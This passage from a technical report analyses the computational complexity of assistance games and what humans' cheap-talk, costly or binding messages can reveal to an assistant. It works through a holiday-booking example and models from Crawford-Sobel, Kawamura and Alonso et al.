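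In 1967, John Harsanyi handled this infinite hierarchy by letting a player's type describe her beliefs about the other players' types as well as her payoffs. In our example, the assistant's record becomes its type, and the four probabilities in the table determine the beliefs at every level. In 1985, Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed that a single "universal" type space can represent every coherent hierarchy of beliefs, so Harsanyi's approach loses nothing in principle. But that space is infinite even if Ann has only two possible reward functions. In practice, a modeller picks a small part of it, such as our table, and assumes that all the players know which part.

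Interactive POMDPs, which Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced in 2005, instead cut the hierarchy off at a chosen level. They describe the problem from one agent's point of view, with a hidden state that includes models of the other agents. Those models can contain beliefs about the first agent, and so on down to the chosen level, where the modeller assumes how an agent behaves. The first agent then has a single-agent planning problem. It looks for the best reply to its models of the others, and that reply need not be part of an equilibrium.

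In the original holiday example, suppose Ann is honest at the lowest level. One level up, the assistant trusts her. At the next level, Ann expects to be trusted and always says "rigid". One level above that, the assistant expects this and books the lake after "rigid". We can assume that it also books the lake after "flexible", taking that message at face value.

| | Honest Ann | Ann who always says "rigid" |
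|---|---|---|
| Assistant that trusts her | 3.6 | 3 |
| Assistant that expects her to lie | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The entries are the expected sums of Ann's and Bob's payoffs. Reasoning to a higher level gains 0.2 if Ann lies and loses 0.4 if she is honest, so adding levels doesn't necessarily improve the assistant's decisions. If the assistant is unsure whether Ann is honest and gives that a probability h, trusting her is worth 3.6h + 3(1 − h) = 3 + 0.6h. This is more than the 3.2 it gets from reasoning to the higher level when h is above 1/3. The designer then has to estimate what fraction of people are honest with an assistant that trusts them, and that fraction may change once people learn how the assistant works.

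## How hard the problem becomes to compute

We could solve the holiday example by hand because it has two types, three trips and one message. For larger games, complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory an algorithm needs in the worst case grows with the size of the problem. The best-known results on planning with several agents show that it is very hard in the worst case, but they cover a much larger class of games than assistance games. For assistance games, the difficulty depends on whether the humans agree, how many types they can have, and what we want to compute.

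### The classes and the questions

The size n of a problem is the length of its description, which here means the tables of states, actions, probabilities and rewards. These are the classes we need:

- **P**: problems an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows like a fixed power of n, such as n².
- **NP**: yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, can we colour a map with three colours so that neighbouring countries always differ? The colouring itself is the proof.
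- **PSPACE**: problems an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- **EXP**: problems an algorithm can solve in exponential time.
- **NEXP**: like NP, but the proof may be exponentially long and checking it may take exponential time.
- **NEXP with an NP oracle**: like NEXP, but the checker also gets instant answers to NP questions.
- **PPAD**: search problems in which a path-following argument guarantees a solution. A short program describes a huge network of one-way paths, and we know where one path starts. That path must end somewhere, but following it to the end may take exponentially many steps.

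Each of the first six classes contains the ones before it. P is smaller than EXP, and therefore than NEXP, but nobody has proved that P differs from NP or even from PSPACE. A problem is hard for a class if we can efficiently translate every problem in the class into it. A hard problem is complete for the class if it also belongs to it.

PPAD doesn't fit into this ranking, because its problems always have a solution and the only difficulty is finding it. We therefore can't tell which of two models is harder by comparing the complexity of deciding whether one has a policy worth at least K with the complexity of finding an equilibrium in the other.

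### Agents who can't compare notes

The standard question about an MDP or a POMDP is whether some policy has an expected total reward of at least K, when the number of steps is smaller than the number of states. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that this question is P-complete for MDPs and PSPACE-complete for POMDPs. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that the same question about joint policies in a Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete with two or more agents. Since P is smaller than NEXP, no polynomial-time algorithm can answer it. If EXP is smaller than NEXP, as most researchers believe, some cases take more than exponential time.

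The question is in NEXP because a joint policy can serve as the proof, though it is long. With two possible observations per step, an agent that acts ten times needs an action for each of 1,023 possible histories, and each additional step roughly doubles that number.

The proof shows that the question is also NEXP-hard by translating a NEXP-complete tiling problem into a Dec-POMDP. The tiling problem is to decide whether a square board can be filled using several types of tile, given a particular tile for the top left corner and lists of which tiles may lie next to each other horizontally and vertically. The description gives the board's width in binary, so about 20 digits are enough for a board a million squares wide, which has a trillion squares.

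The simplest version of the translation is in an earlier, shorter conference paper with the same title by Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000). It works like the cross-examination of two suspects in separate rooms. Chance picks two squares and reveals one to each agent, bit by bit. For the board above, this takes about 80 steps. Each agent then names a tile for its own square without knowing the other's. The agents score 0 if their answers pass these checks, and −1 otherwise:

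- If both have the same square, they must name the same tile.
- If the first agent has the top left corner, it must name the required tile.
- If the second agent's square is directly to the right of the first agent's, the two tiles must be allowed side by side.
- If the second agent's square is directly below the first agent's, the two tiles must be allowed one above the other.

Two agents who have agreed on a correct tiling always pass, and agents who always pass must both use the same correct tiling because any two squares can come up. So a joint policy worth at least 0 exists exactly when we can tile the board. The Dec-POMDP stays small because its state only tracks how the two squares are related, not which squares they are.

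Allen (2015) explains in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* that the proof fails if the agents know both squares, because they could then name matching tiles whenever the squares were the same, without using any actual tiling. A single planner in a POMDP sees every observation, so we can't test it by asking about each square separately.

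Bernstein, Givan and colleagues also proved that the question remains NEXP-complete when the agents' combined observations reveal the full state. Ann, Bob and the assistant would also know the full state if they pooled what they know, but that alone doesn't make planning easy.

### Adding a rival team

In *Competition adds complexity*, Goldsmith and Mundhenk consider two teams of equal size and ask whether the first team has policies that give each of its members a positive expected total reward whatever the second team does. This question is complete for NEXP with an NP oracle when each team has at least two agents.

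In their proof, both teams must answer questions about how they tile a board. The first team needs a correct tiling of its board. The second team tries to tile another board whose top row repeats the bottom row of the first. The first team wins if it has a correct tiling that the second team can't continue. The problem is therefore to decide whether such a tiling exists. Once we have guessed the first team's policies, we can use the oracle to check whether any reply defeats them.

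This question is about a guarantee rather than an equilibrium, and the guarantee must hold even against rivals who would harm themselves to harm the first team. An assistant may not need that much protection against Bob if he only wants a good holiday.

Goldsmith and Mundhenk left open the one-against-one case, because a lone agent has no teammate whose answers we could compare with its own. Allen considers a variant in which the first team only has to do well against replies that also give the second team a positive total. He presents a proof that this variant is equally hard for teams of any size, including one against one.

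However, the proof as printed has a gap. An inconsistent pair of tiles lowers each player's payoff by only 1, and on a 100 by 100 board, the probability that two random squares coincide or touch is at most 5 in 10,000. So the second player can give false answers that trigger a huge penalty for the first and still expect a positive total, even when the first player has a tiling that should win. We should therefore treat the one-against-one case as open.

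### Less memory and no fixed end

The problem becomes easier if each agent's action may depend only on its current observation. A policy is then a short table, and an algorithm can calculate its value in polynomial time. Goldsmith and Mundhenk prove that deciding whether such policies can give every agent a positive expected total reward is NP-complete for two or more agents. Earlier work had shown the same for one agent. But policies without memory may be worth much less, because an assistant that forgot what Ann did earlier couldn't combine evidence about her type from several steps.

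The problem is harder without a fixed horizon. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that no algorithm can always decide whether an infinite-horizon POMDP has a policy worth more than a given threshold. Allen notes that this extends to partially observable stochastic games, which include POMDPs as a special case. With discounting, the exact comparison with the threshold is still undecidable, but we can approximate the best value as closely as we like by cutting the problem off after enough steps.

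### What carries over to fixed types

In an assistance game, each human's only private information is a fixed type, and the description of the game lists all the types. In the tiling proof, each agent's private information is a square, which it receives as a long stream of bits. There are a trillion possible squares, but the description doesn't have to list them. If we made each agent's square its type, the list would have a trillion entries, and the translation into an assistance game would no longer be efficient.

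The next two paragraphs give bounds for the case where the players share a payoff. We inferred these bounds from how the coordinator updates its belief, and they are not published theorems.

The coordinator learns only by ruling out types and rescaling the remaining probabilities, so its belief is always the prior restricted to the types still possible. With five types, there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 nonempty sets of possible types. From a known starting state, a one-human game with 100 world states has at most 100 × 31 = 3,100 combinations of state and belief, however long it lasts. The coordinator's problem is therefore a finite MDP. We can solve it exactly even when the game has no fixed end, so the undecidability result for POMDPs doesn't apply.

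If the game ends after fewer steps than there are states, an algorithm can try the coordinator's tables one after another, reusing the same memory for each. Deciding whether some joint policy has a value of at least K is then in PSPACE for any fixed number of humans who share a payoff, so the problem can't be NEXP-complete unless PSPACE and NEXP are the same class.

The problem is still hard, as a small version of the cross-examination shows. Suppose Ann and Bob share a payoff, and each one's type is a country on a map. The prior allows every pair in which the two countries are the same or neighbours, and no other pairs. Ann and Bob each privately name one of three colours. They score 0 if they name the same colour for the same country or different colours for neighbouring countries, and −1 otherwise. They can guarantee a score of 0 exactly when three colours are enough for the map. Deciding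 whether three colours are enough is NP-hard, so the problem is NP-hard even with two humans and a single step. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1982 that a simple decision problem with two decision makers is NP-complete.

The NEXP result can apply again if there are too many types to list. In the programming example from *AssistanceZero*, the type is the set of tests that the finished code should pass. With 40 possible tests, there are 2⁴⁰ sets, or about a trillion. If a short program calculates the reward from a 40-bit type, the tiling proof works in a single step, using two humans whose types are squares on the huge board. The worst case therefore depends partly on how the designer describes the humans' preferences.

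### The limit with one human

Finding the best plan is hard even with one human and a single exchange. In July 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to find a pair of policies guaranteed to earn more than 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) of the best possible reward. This holds even if the reward is always 0 or 1 and the human's action serves only as a message.

The proof starts from the maximum coverage problem, which is to choose k sets from a list so that together they contain as many elements as possible. The elements become equally likely types, and the sets become the assistant's actions. An action gives a reward of 1 if its set contains the human's type. The human can send one of k messages, so an assistant that always responds to a given message with the same action can use at most k different actions.

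Suppose there are six possible goals and two messages, and the assistant has three actions:

| Action | Goals it satisfies |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B | 1, 2, 5 |
| C | 3, 4, 6 |

The best plan uses B and C, which together satisfy all six goals. A plan that starts with A, the most useful single action, satisfies only five. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to distinguish long lists of sets where some k sets cover everything from those where no k sets cover noticeably more than 63 percent.

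The 63 percent limit also applies to learning through repeated play. If an efficient algorithm's average reward reliably approached a larger fraction of the optimum, we could turn a coverage problem into an assistance game, draw goals at random, let the algorithm play, and tell from its average reward which of Feige's two cases we had. This would solve NP problems with a fast randomised algorithm that never wrongly answers "yes" and has a limited chance of missing a true "yes". The problems such algorithms can solve form the class RP, so no efficient learner can beat the limit unless RP = NP. The limit applies even when a single planner controls both players, so better coordination can't remove it.

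The algorithm that reaches 63 percent relies on the shared payoff. Each pairing of a human action with an assistant response is an option for the human. Because she picks the option that is best for both players, adding another never lowers the reward, and it helps less when she already has more options. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use these diminishing returns to find a good plan without searching every combination.

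This property no longer holds when the humans disagree. If a flexible Ann can get only the lake, the sum of her and Bob's utilities is 4. If the assistant also offers the mountains, she chooses them and the sum falls to 3. The hardness result still applies to games with several humans, since the one-human game is a special case, but the 63 percent guarantee no longer applies.

The guarantee also requires the sequence of types to be fixed before play begins. If the types can depend on how the players have acted so far, more computing power doesn't help. With three types and two messages, an adversary can keep any pair of learners an average of at least 1/6 per round below the best fixed plan.

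### What disagreement adds

To isolate the effect of disagreement, we can consider a case where Ann and Bob each choose one action, the assistant does nothing, and nobody has private information. This is an ordinary two-player game, which we can write as a table of payoffs. If Ann and Bob always receive the same payoff, the largest entry in the table is both an equilibrium and the best outcome, so we can find it in a single pass through the table.

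Chen and Deng proved in 2006 that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete in games where the players' payoffs differ. Multi-principal assistance games include these games as a special case, so finding a Nash equilibrium in a multi-principal assistance game is PPAD-hard. Finding the best equilibrium is NP-hard, a result Ananthakrishnan and colleagues attribute to Gilboa and Zemel (1989).

PPAD-hardness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness, because the problems in PPAD could all turn out to be easy even if P and NP differ. But nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-hard problem.

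Deng and colleagues showed that approximating a stationary equilibrium is PPAD-complete in discounted games where every player sees the state. Jin and colleagues proved that stationary equilibria remain hard to find even when at most one player acts in each state, so having the humans take turns does not by itself make the problem easy.

When players have private information and communicate through cheap talk, finding a good equilibrium can be hard even if finding some equilibrium is easy. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies one informed sender and one receiver, each with their own payoffs. As in the holiday example, there is always an equilibrium in which the messages reveal nothing. But it is NP-hard to find an equilibrium whose payoff to the sender, or whose total payoff to both players, is within a certain constant of the highest possible.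 For the sender's payoff, the constant in the proof is only 1/113,792 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so the proof leaves open whether coarser approximations are easy.

Babichenko and colleagues also prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some equilibrium gives the receiver more than it would get by ignoring all messages. For assistance, the receiver's payoff is more relevant than total welfare, because an assistant's payoff already is the humans' total, whereas total welfare in their model also includes the receiver's own payoff.

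We can translate the sender-receiver problem into an assistance game in which Ann is the sender and Bob says nothing. We choose Bob's utility so that his and Ann's add up to the receiver's payoff in the original problem, so deciding whether an assistant can gain anything by listening to Ann is NP-hard. Bob's utility may have to vary with Ann's type, so their types have to be correlated. The argument doesn't settle how hard the question is when their types are independent.

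Some cases are easy to compute. Babichenko and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for the sender's best equilibrium when the number of types is fixed, and a linear-time one when the receiver has only two actions. The polynomial-time algorithm applies to the holiday example, which has two types.

The problem is easier too when the sender can commit to a way of choosing messages, because a linear program then finds her best one efficiently. A linear program also finds the best rule for a holiday assistant that can commit. The program's unknowns are the probabilities of each trip after each report, and both the expected sum and the conditions for Ann to be honest are linear in them.

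### When sharing information helps

In *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, Liu and Zhang (2023) identify games that an algorithm can solve approximately in quasi-polynomial time. One example of quasi-polynomial growth is n^(log₂ n). For n = 1,000, this is about 10³⁰, compared with 10⁶ for n² and about 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ.

Their algorithm needs the agents' combined observations to be informative about the state. If two beliefs b and b′ differ by some amount, the probabilities they imply for the next observation must differ by at least a fraction γ of that amount:

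‖Oᵀb − Oᵀb′‖₁ ≥ γ‖b − b′‖₁.

Here O lists the probability of each observation in each state, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. This γ is not the discount factor. For the sensor from the first section, which identifies the correct room out of two 85 percent of the time, γ is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7.

The agents must also share information in one of several ways that keep their common beliefs independent of their strategies, such as sharing everything immediately or after one step.

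Under these conditions, someone who starts with the wrong belief but updates it on recent observations soon comes close to the correct one, so the algorithm can keep only the most recent shared information. The length of history it must keep grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, the number of steps and the required accuracy. The algorithm then works backwards from the last step and solves a small game for each possible recent history.

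The algorithm finds an approximate Nash equilibrium if the players' interests are identical or exactly opposed, and an approximate correlated equilibrium otherwise, which avoids the PPAD-hard search for a Nash equilibrium. Even with a shared payoff, a Nash equilibrium may be far from the best plan. Liu and Zhang prove that choosing the best tables for even one step is NP-hard with two agents. They find nearly optimal team plans only under further assumptions, for example that only one agent affects the state at each step and that the reward is a sum of separate terms for each agent.

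They also show that finding an approximate equilibrium is PSPACE-hard in general when only one of the two conditions holds, whether that is informative observations or information sharing. This is true even if the players have the same payoff.

Assistance games meet the first condition because the players' combined observations reveal the state and every type, so γ is 1. But lasting private types break the second condition by making beliefs depend on strategies, as the previous section explained. Ann could restore it by revealing her type after one step, but revealing it truthfully may not be in her interest.

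### The refuted hypothesis

Some lower bounds in this field rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas, takes time exponential in the number of variables, n. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted it with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published its own refutation the same month in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which presents an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential function of n.

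None of the hardness results above assumed this hypothesis. The lower bound for Dec-POMDPs follows from the proof that P and NEXP differ. The NP-hardness results and the 63 percent limit on efficient learning are also unaffected, because neither refutation gives a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT, and P versus NP remains open.

Two related results did assume the hypothesis. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, whose work on single-agent POMDPs Liu and Zhang extend, used it to argue that quasi-polynomial time is essentially the best possible when observations are informative. Braverman, Ko and Weinstein used it to show that finding an approximate equilibrium with nearly the highest total payoff takes quasi-polynomial time, even in two-player games without private information. Both lower bounds are now unsupported. Polynomial-time algorithms for these problems may exist, but the refutations don't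 provide any.

The table lists the main results and how far each applies to assistance games whose descriptions list every type.

| Exact question | Setting | Difficulty | Assistance games with listed types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is some policy worth at least K? | POMDP, fixed end | PSPACE-complete | With one human, NP-hard and in PSPACE (upper bound inferred) |
| Is some joint policy worth at least K? | Dec-POMDP with two or more agents, fixed end | NEXP-complete (Bernstein and colleagues) | With a shared payoff, NP-hard and in PSPACE (upper bound inferred) |
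| Can one team guarantee each member a positive total? | Two teams of at least two, fixed end | Complete for NEXP with an NP oracle (Goldsmith and Mundhenk) | Not established |
| Can policies without memory give every agent a positive total? | Partially observable stochastic game, fixed end | NP-complete (Goldsmith and Mundhenk) | Still in NP |
| Is some policy worth more than K? | POMDP, no fixed end | Undecidable | Decidable with a shared payoff and discounting (inferred) |
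| Find a pair of policies that earns more than 63 percent of the optimum | One human, single exchange | NP-hard (Ananthakrishnan and colleagues) | Applies directly |
| Find a Nash equilibrium | Two players, one move each, different payoffs | PPAD-complete | PPAD-hard |
| Find an approximate stationary equilibrium | Discounted game, everyone sees the state | PPAD-complete | PPAD-hard |
| Does some equilibrium give the receiver more than ignoring messages would? | Cheap talk with one sender | NP-complete (Babichenko and colleagues) | NP-hard if types can be correlated (inferred) |
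| Find an approximate equilibrium | Informative observations and shared information | Quasi-polynomial time (Liu and Zhang) | Does not apply while types stay private |

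## What the humans' messages can reveal

An assistant with unlimited computing power would still have to learn the humans' types from what they say and do. In the holiday example, Ann's messages reveal nothing in equilibrium. That result is extreme because Ann wants the same trip whichever type she is. When people's wishes vary more from type to type, messages usually reveal something. How much they reveal depends on whether lying carries a penalty and on who can make a binding promise.

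Four arrangements are easy to confuse:

- In cheap talk, messages cost nothing and bind nobody. Ann learns her type and says something, and the assistant then does whatever looks best given its new belief.
- With a costly signal, Ann gives something up to send a particular message.
- With a binding report, the assistant has committed in advance to a rule that fixes its response to every message.
- In persuasion with commitment, usually called Bayesian persuasion, Ann commits to how her messages will depend on her type before she learns it.

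We have already seen cheap talk and a binding rule in the holiday example. With persuasion, Ann promises to say "rigid" whenever she is rigid and two thirds of the time when she is flexible. After hearing "rigid", the assistant gives each type a probability of 1/2, so it is just willing to book the mountains. It books them 80 percent of the time, and Ann's payoff averages 2.8. The promise has to bind her, because once she knows she is flexible, she would rather say "rigid" every time.

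| Arrangement | Who is bound | Ann | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | Nobody | 1.2 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Costly signal (cost of 1) | Nobody | 2 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Persuasion | Ann | 2.8 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Binding report | The assistant | 2 | 1.47 | 3.47 |

Persuasion helps Ann at Bob's expense and leaves their total welfare unchanged. After "flexible", the assistant books the lake, as it would have without the message, and after "rigid" it is indifferent between the lake and the mountains. Of these four arrangements, only commitment by the assistant raises total welfare.

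Another line of research, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces to 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom, assumes that people can withhold information but can't fake it. If a rigid Ann could prove she was rigid, she would, so the assistant could infer from her silence that she was flexible. It could then carry out the coordinator's plan, worth 3.6. But people can rarely prove how much they would enjoy something.

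### One sender with a bias

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyzed what cheap talk can reveal when sender and receiver want slightly different things. In the standard example, the sender knows a number θ between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The receiver chooses a number y and loses (y − θ)². The sender loses (y − θ − b)², so she wants y to exceed θ by her bias b.

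Let b be 0.05. If the receiver took reports literally, a sender with θ = 0.5 would report 0.55. A receiver who expected this would subtract 0.05, which would give the sender a reason to add more. Therefore, only vague reports can be credible. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium the sender in effect reveals only which of several intervals contains θ. The receiver then chooses the middle of that interval.

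Each cut between intervals falls where the sender is indifferent between the messages on either side, so her favourite outcome there, θ + b, must lie halfway between the midpoints of the two intervals. This makes every interval longer than the one below it by 4b, which is 0.2 here. Three intervals fill the range if their lengths are 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, so the cuts are at 0.133 and 0.467. At the second cut, the sender wants 0.517, which is halfway between the midpoints 0.3 and 0.733. Four intervals wouldn't fit, because their lengths would add up to more than 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, and the range has length 1.

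The receiver's average loss is 0.016, compared with 0.083 if the sender says nothing. Two-interval and one-interval equilibria also exist, but before the sender learns θ, both players prefer the three-interval equilibrium. A smaller bias allows more intervals, and with a bias of 1/4 or more the sender can't reveal anything. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof.

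This structure depends on θ being a single number and on the players' preferences changing smoothly with it. In games with arbitrary lists of types and actions, good cheap-talk equilibria can be NP-hard to find. They may also be inefficient, leaving gains that a planner could recover. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information*, prove that for almost all payoffs, a cheap-talk outcome is Pareto-optimal only if nobody randomises.

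### Two humans and an average

An assistant has no bias of this kind. If Ann were the only human, it would want exactly what she wants, and she could tell it the truth. Her messages become unreliable because the assistant also has to consider Bob. *Constrained Communication with Multiple Agents* (Kawamura, 2007) analyses this situation, in which a decision maker wants to maximise the sum of everyone's utilities, must choose one outcome for the whole group, and can't commit to a rule.

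Suppose Ann and Bob will divide their holiday between the mountains and the sea. Each has an ideal share of time to spend in the mountains, θ_A for Ann and θ_B for Bob, and knows only their own. The two ideals are independent, and each is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. If the assistant books a share y, Ann loses (y − θ_A)² and Bob loses (y − θ_B)². The sum of these losses is smallest when y is the average of the two ideals, so the assistant books the average of its estimates of them.

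Suppose Ann's ideal is 0.7 and the assistant believes whatever it hears. Bob's ideal is 0.5 on average, so if Ann tells the truth, she can expect a booking of (0.7 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.6. Reporting 0.9 would raise the expected booking to 0.7. Bob's message also makes the booking vary, but Ann can't affect that variation, so her choice depends only on the expected booking. In general, she should report an ideal twice as far from 1/2 as her real one, or as close to that as the range allows. The same is true of Bob, and each of them has a reason to exaggerate unless their ideal is exactly 1/2.

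Intervals are again the most that messages can convey. To find the cuts, let x_k be the distance of the k-th cut from 1/2, counted as negative below 1/2. A cut at 0.6 has x = 0.1, and the ends of the range are at −0.5 and 0.5. On this scale, the midpoints of the intervals on either side of the cut are (x_{k−1} + x_k) / 2 and (x_k + x_{k+1}) / 2. Bob's ideal is 0 on average, and the assistant gives it half the weight, so Ann's two messages lead to expected bookings half as far out:

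(x_{k−1} + x_k) / 4 and (x_k + x_{k+1}) / 4.

If Ann's ideal lies exactly on the cut, she must be indifferent between the two messages. Her ideal must therefore be halfway between the expected bookings:

x_k = (x_{k−1} + 2x_k + x_{k+1}) / 8,

which simplifies to

6x_k = x_{k−1} + x_{k+1}.

With three messages, symmetry puts the cuts at −x and x from the midpoint, so 6x = −x + 0.5 and x = 1/14. The cuts are then at 3/7 and 4/7. We can check this with an Ann whose ideal is 4/7, or about 0.571. Her expected booking is 0.5 if she sends the middle message and 0.643 if she sends the top one, and her ideal is exactly halfway between them.

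There is no limit to the number of messages, unlike in the example with a bias, because an Ann near 1/2 has almost no reason to exaggerate. But the additional cuts crowd together around 1/2. In the finest equilibrium, each cut is about 5.8 times as far from 1/2 as the next one in, and the outermost cut on the upper side is at

1/2 + (3 − 2√2) / 2 ≈ 0.586.

Everyone with an ideal above 0.586 therefore sends one message, and everyone below 0.414 sends another. These two groups make up 83 percent of possible types. The assistant can't tell whether Ann wants slightly more time in the mountains than by the sea or never wants to see the sea at all.

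The next table shows how much this matters. The third column gives the assistant's uncertainty (variance) about each ideal after the message, as a percentage of its uncertainty before.

| Messages for each human | Cuts | Uncertainty left | Expected total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 25% | 0.104 |
| 3 | 0.429, 0.571 | 16% | 0.097 |
| 4 | 0.417, 0.5, 0.583 | 15% | 0.095 |
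| Unlimited | Crowded around 0.5 | 14% | 0.095 |
| Truthful reports (not an equilibrium) | | 0% | 0.083 |

Even a fully informed assistant can't avoid a loss of 0.083, because Ann and Bob want different things. A choice between two messages removes 75 percent of the remaining loss, and an unlimited vocabulary removes only 86 percent. A more detailed questionnaire therefore achieves little in this example.

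As the number of humans n grows, each message has less influence and people are more tempted to exaggerate. The 6 in the condition for the cuts becomes 4n − 2, and the outermost cut in the finest equilibrium moves from 0.586 with two humans to 0.551 with three and 0.513 with ten. Communication approaches a choice between "more" and "less", and someone who can give only two answers can't exaggerate. Kawamura suggests that this may explain why people so often answer yes-or-no questions in consultations about matters of degree, such as the pace of a lecture course.

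### Managers reporting to headquarters

The averaging example assumes that Ann doesn't care about Bob at all and that they must take exactly the same trip. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, let both assumptions vary. In their model, two managers each know the local conditions of their own division, θ₁ or θ₂, and report to a headquarters that makes a decision for each division, d₁ and d₂. The first division's profit is

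−(d₁ − θ₁)² − δ(d₁ − d₂)²,

and the second division's is the mirror image. The number δ measures how important it is for the two decisions to match. Headquarters maximises total profit. Each manager puts a weight of λ on their own division and 1 − λ on the other, where λ is between 1/2 and 1.

A manager wants headquarters to believe that local conditions are more extreme than they are, by a factor of 1 + b, where

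b = (2λ − 1)δ / (λ + δ).

Ann and Bob's case is the limit in which λ is 1 and only coordination matters, so δ grows without bound. Then b approaches 1, and each wants to double their distance from the average, as we found above. The condition that Alonso and colleagues derive for the cuts also becomes 6x_k = x_{k−1} + x_{k+1}.

Their formula for the uncertainty left in the finest equilibrium, b / (3 + 4b), gives 1/7, or about 14 percent, in this limit, where b = 1. If Ann and Bob each put a quarter of their weight on the other's happiness, b falls to 1/2 and the uncertainty to 10 percent. The same happens if they care only about themselves but can take partly separate trips, with δ = 1. If they care about each other as much as about themselves, b is 0 and they reveal everything. Communication therefore worsens gradually as the humans' interests diverge.

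Alonso and colleagues also ask whether the managers would do better without headquarters, talking to each other and each making their own decision. They never reveal more to each other than they would to headquarters, because headquarters cares about both divisions. Yet if they are only slightly biased (λ below 17/28, or about 0.61), total profit is higher when they decide for themselves, however much coordination matters. Each manager can act on exact knowledge of their own conditions, whereas headquarters has only a vague report, and its concern for both divisions doesn't always make up for the lost information.

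### Senders who know the same fact

Some well-known results on cheap talk with several senders are much more optimistic. They concern experts who all know the same fact and advise a decision maker who doesn't.

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) considers two experts who advise a decision maker one after the other. A single round of advice never reveals everything the experts know. Consulting the second expert doesn't help if both are biased in the same direction, but it always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. In that case, a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal can reveal everything.

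*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that full revelation is usually possible when the unknown fact has more than one dimension, even if the experts' interests are very far from the decision maker's. Suppose an outcome has two coordinates. The decision maker wants (0, 0), the first expert wants (1, 0), and the second wants (0, 1). The decision maker can rely on the first expert for the second coordinate and on the second expert for the first. Each expert then influences only the coordinate on which they agree with the decision maker, so neither has a reason to lie, and this would still be true if the 1s were 1,000s. With quadratic losses, it is enough that the two experts' ideal points and the decision maker's do not all lie on one line.

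Fully revealing equilibria can also exist in one dimension, but Battaglini's 1999 working version shows that they rely on contrived beliefs about what a disagreement between the experts means. These equilibria break down if each expert has even a tiny chance of being mistaken.

With three or more informed senders, relying on the majority report makes honesty an equilibrium. Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2024) point out in *Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions* that a single liar can't change that report if everyone else tells the truth.

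All these methods need a second person who knows what the first one knows, but only Ann knows her own wishes. When types are independent, Bob's message is no evidence about Ann's wishes, so the assistant has nothing to check her message against. It can't use Battaglini's method either, because Bob doesn't know Ann's ideal and so can't report on it. Alonso and colleagues give the same reason for the lack of truthful equilibria in their model. *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (Banerjee, Kempe and Kleinberg, 2021) reviews the research on several senders and makes this distinction too. It describes a 2016 model by Li and colleagues in which two senders each know only the quality of their own proposal and want it chosen. As in the averaging example, each sender reveals only an interval.

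Even when people know each other's wishes, their messages may not fully reveal them. Suppose Bob knows whether Ann is flexible in the original holiday example, and the assistant asks them both. Ann says "rigid" and Bob says "flexible". If Ann is telling the truth, the assistant must book the mountains for certain to deter Bob from lying, since he gets nothing there and would gain from any other trip. But if the assistant always books the mountains after these answers, a flexible Ann will say "rigid". So even with two informed senders, no equilibrium reveals Ann's type completely.

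Adding a third person who knows Ann well would make the majority method work, but only against one person lying alone. If that person also preferred the lake, they and Bob could agree to say Ann was flexible whether or not she was.

### Signals that cost something

Ann's claim to be rigid might be more believable if she had to fill in a tedious form to make it. Suppose filling in the form lowers her utility by c. A flexible Ann gets 2 at the lake without the form and 3 − c in the mountains with it, so she won't bother if c is at least 1. A rigid Ann gets 0 at the lake without the form and 3 − c in the mountains with it, so she will fill it in as long as c is at most 3. Any c between 1 and 3 can therefore separate the two types, because the mountains are worth 3 more than the lake to a rigid Ann and only 1 more to a flexible one.

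But the rigid Ann has to pay. Expected welfare is

0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (3 − c) = 3.6 − 0.4c.

At c = 1, the lowest cost that works, the group's total is 3.2, the same as when the assistant books the lake without asking. The group therefore gains nothing, even though the signal reveals everything. Ann's average rises from 1.2 to 2, while Bob's falls from 2 to 1.2. At a higher cost, the group is worse off than with no communication.

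Making the form less burdensome doesn't help either. If c is below 1, there is an equilibrium in which a flexible Ann fills in the form two thirds of the time, and the assistant responds to a completed form by booking the mountains with probability c. Welfare is then 3.2 − 0.8c. The assistant gains nothing from such an ambiguous signal, so filling in the form only lowers welfare.

The binding rule from earlier in the report also discourages a flexible Ann from lying, by sending people who say "rigid" to the sea a third of the time. Like the form, this takes 1 away from a rigid Ann, but Bob enjoys the sea and gains 2/3 on average, so the total loss is only 1/3. A payment from Ann to Bob could in principle avoid even that loss, and a later section returns to payments.

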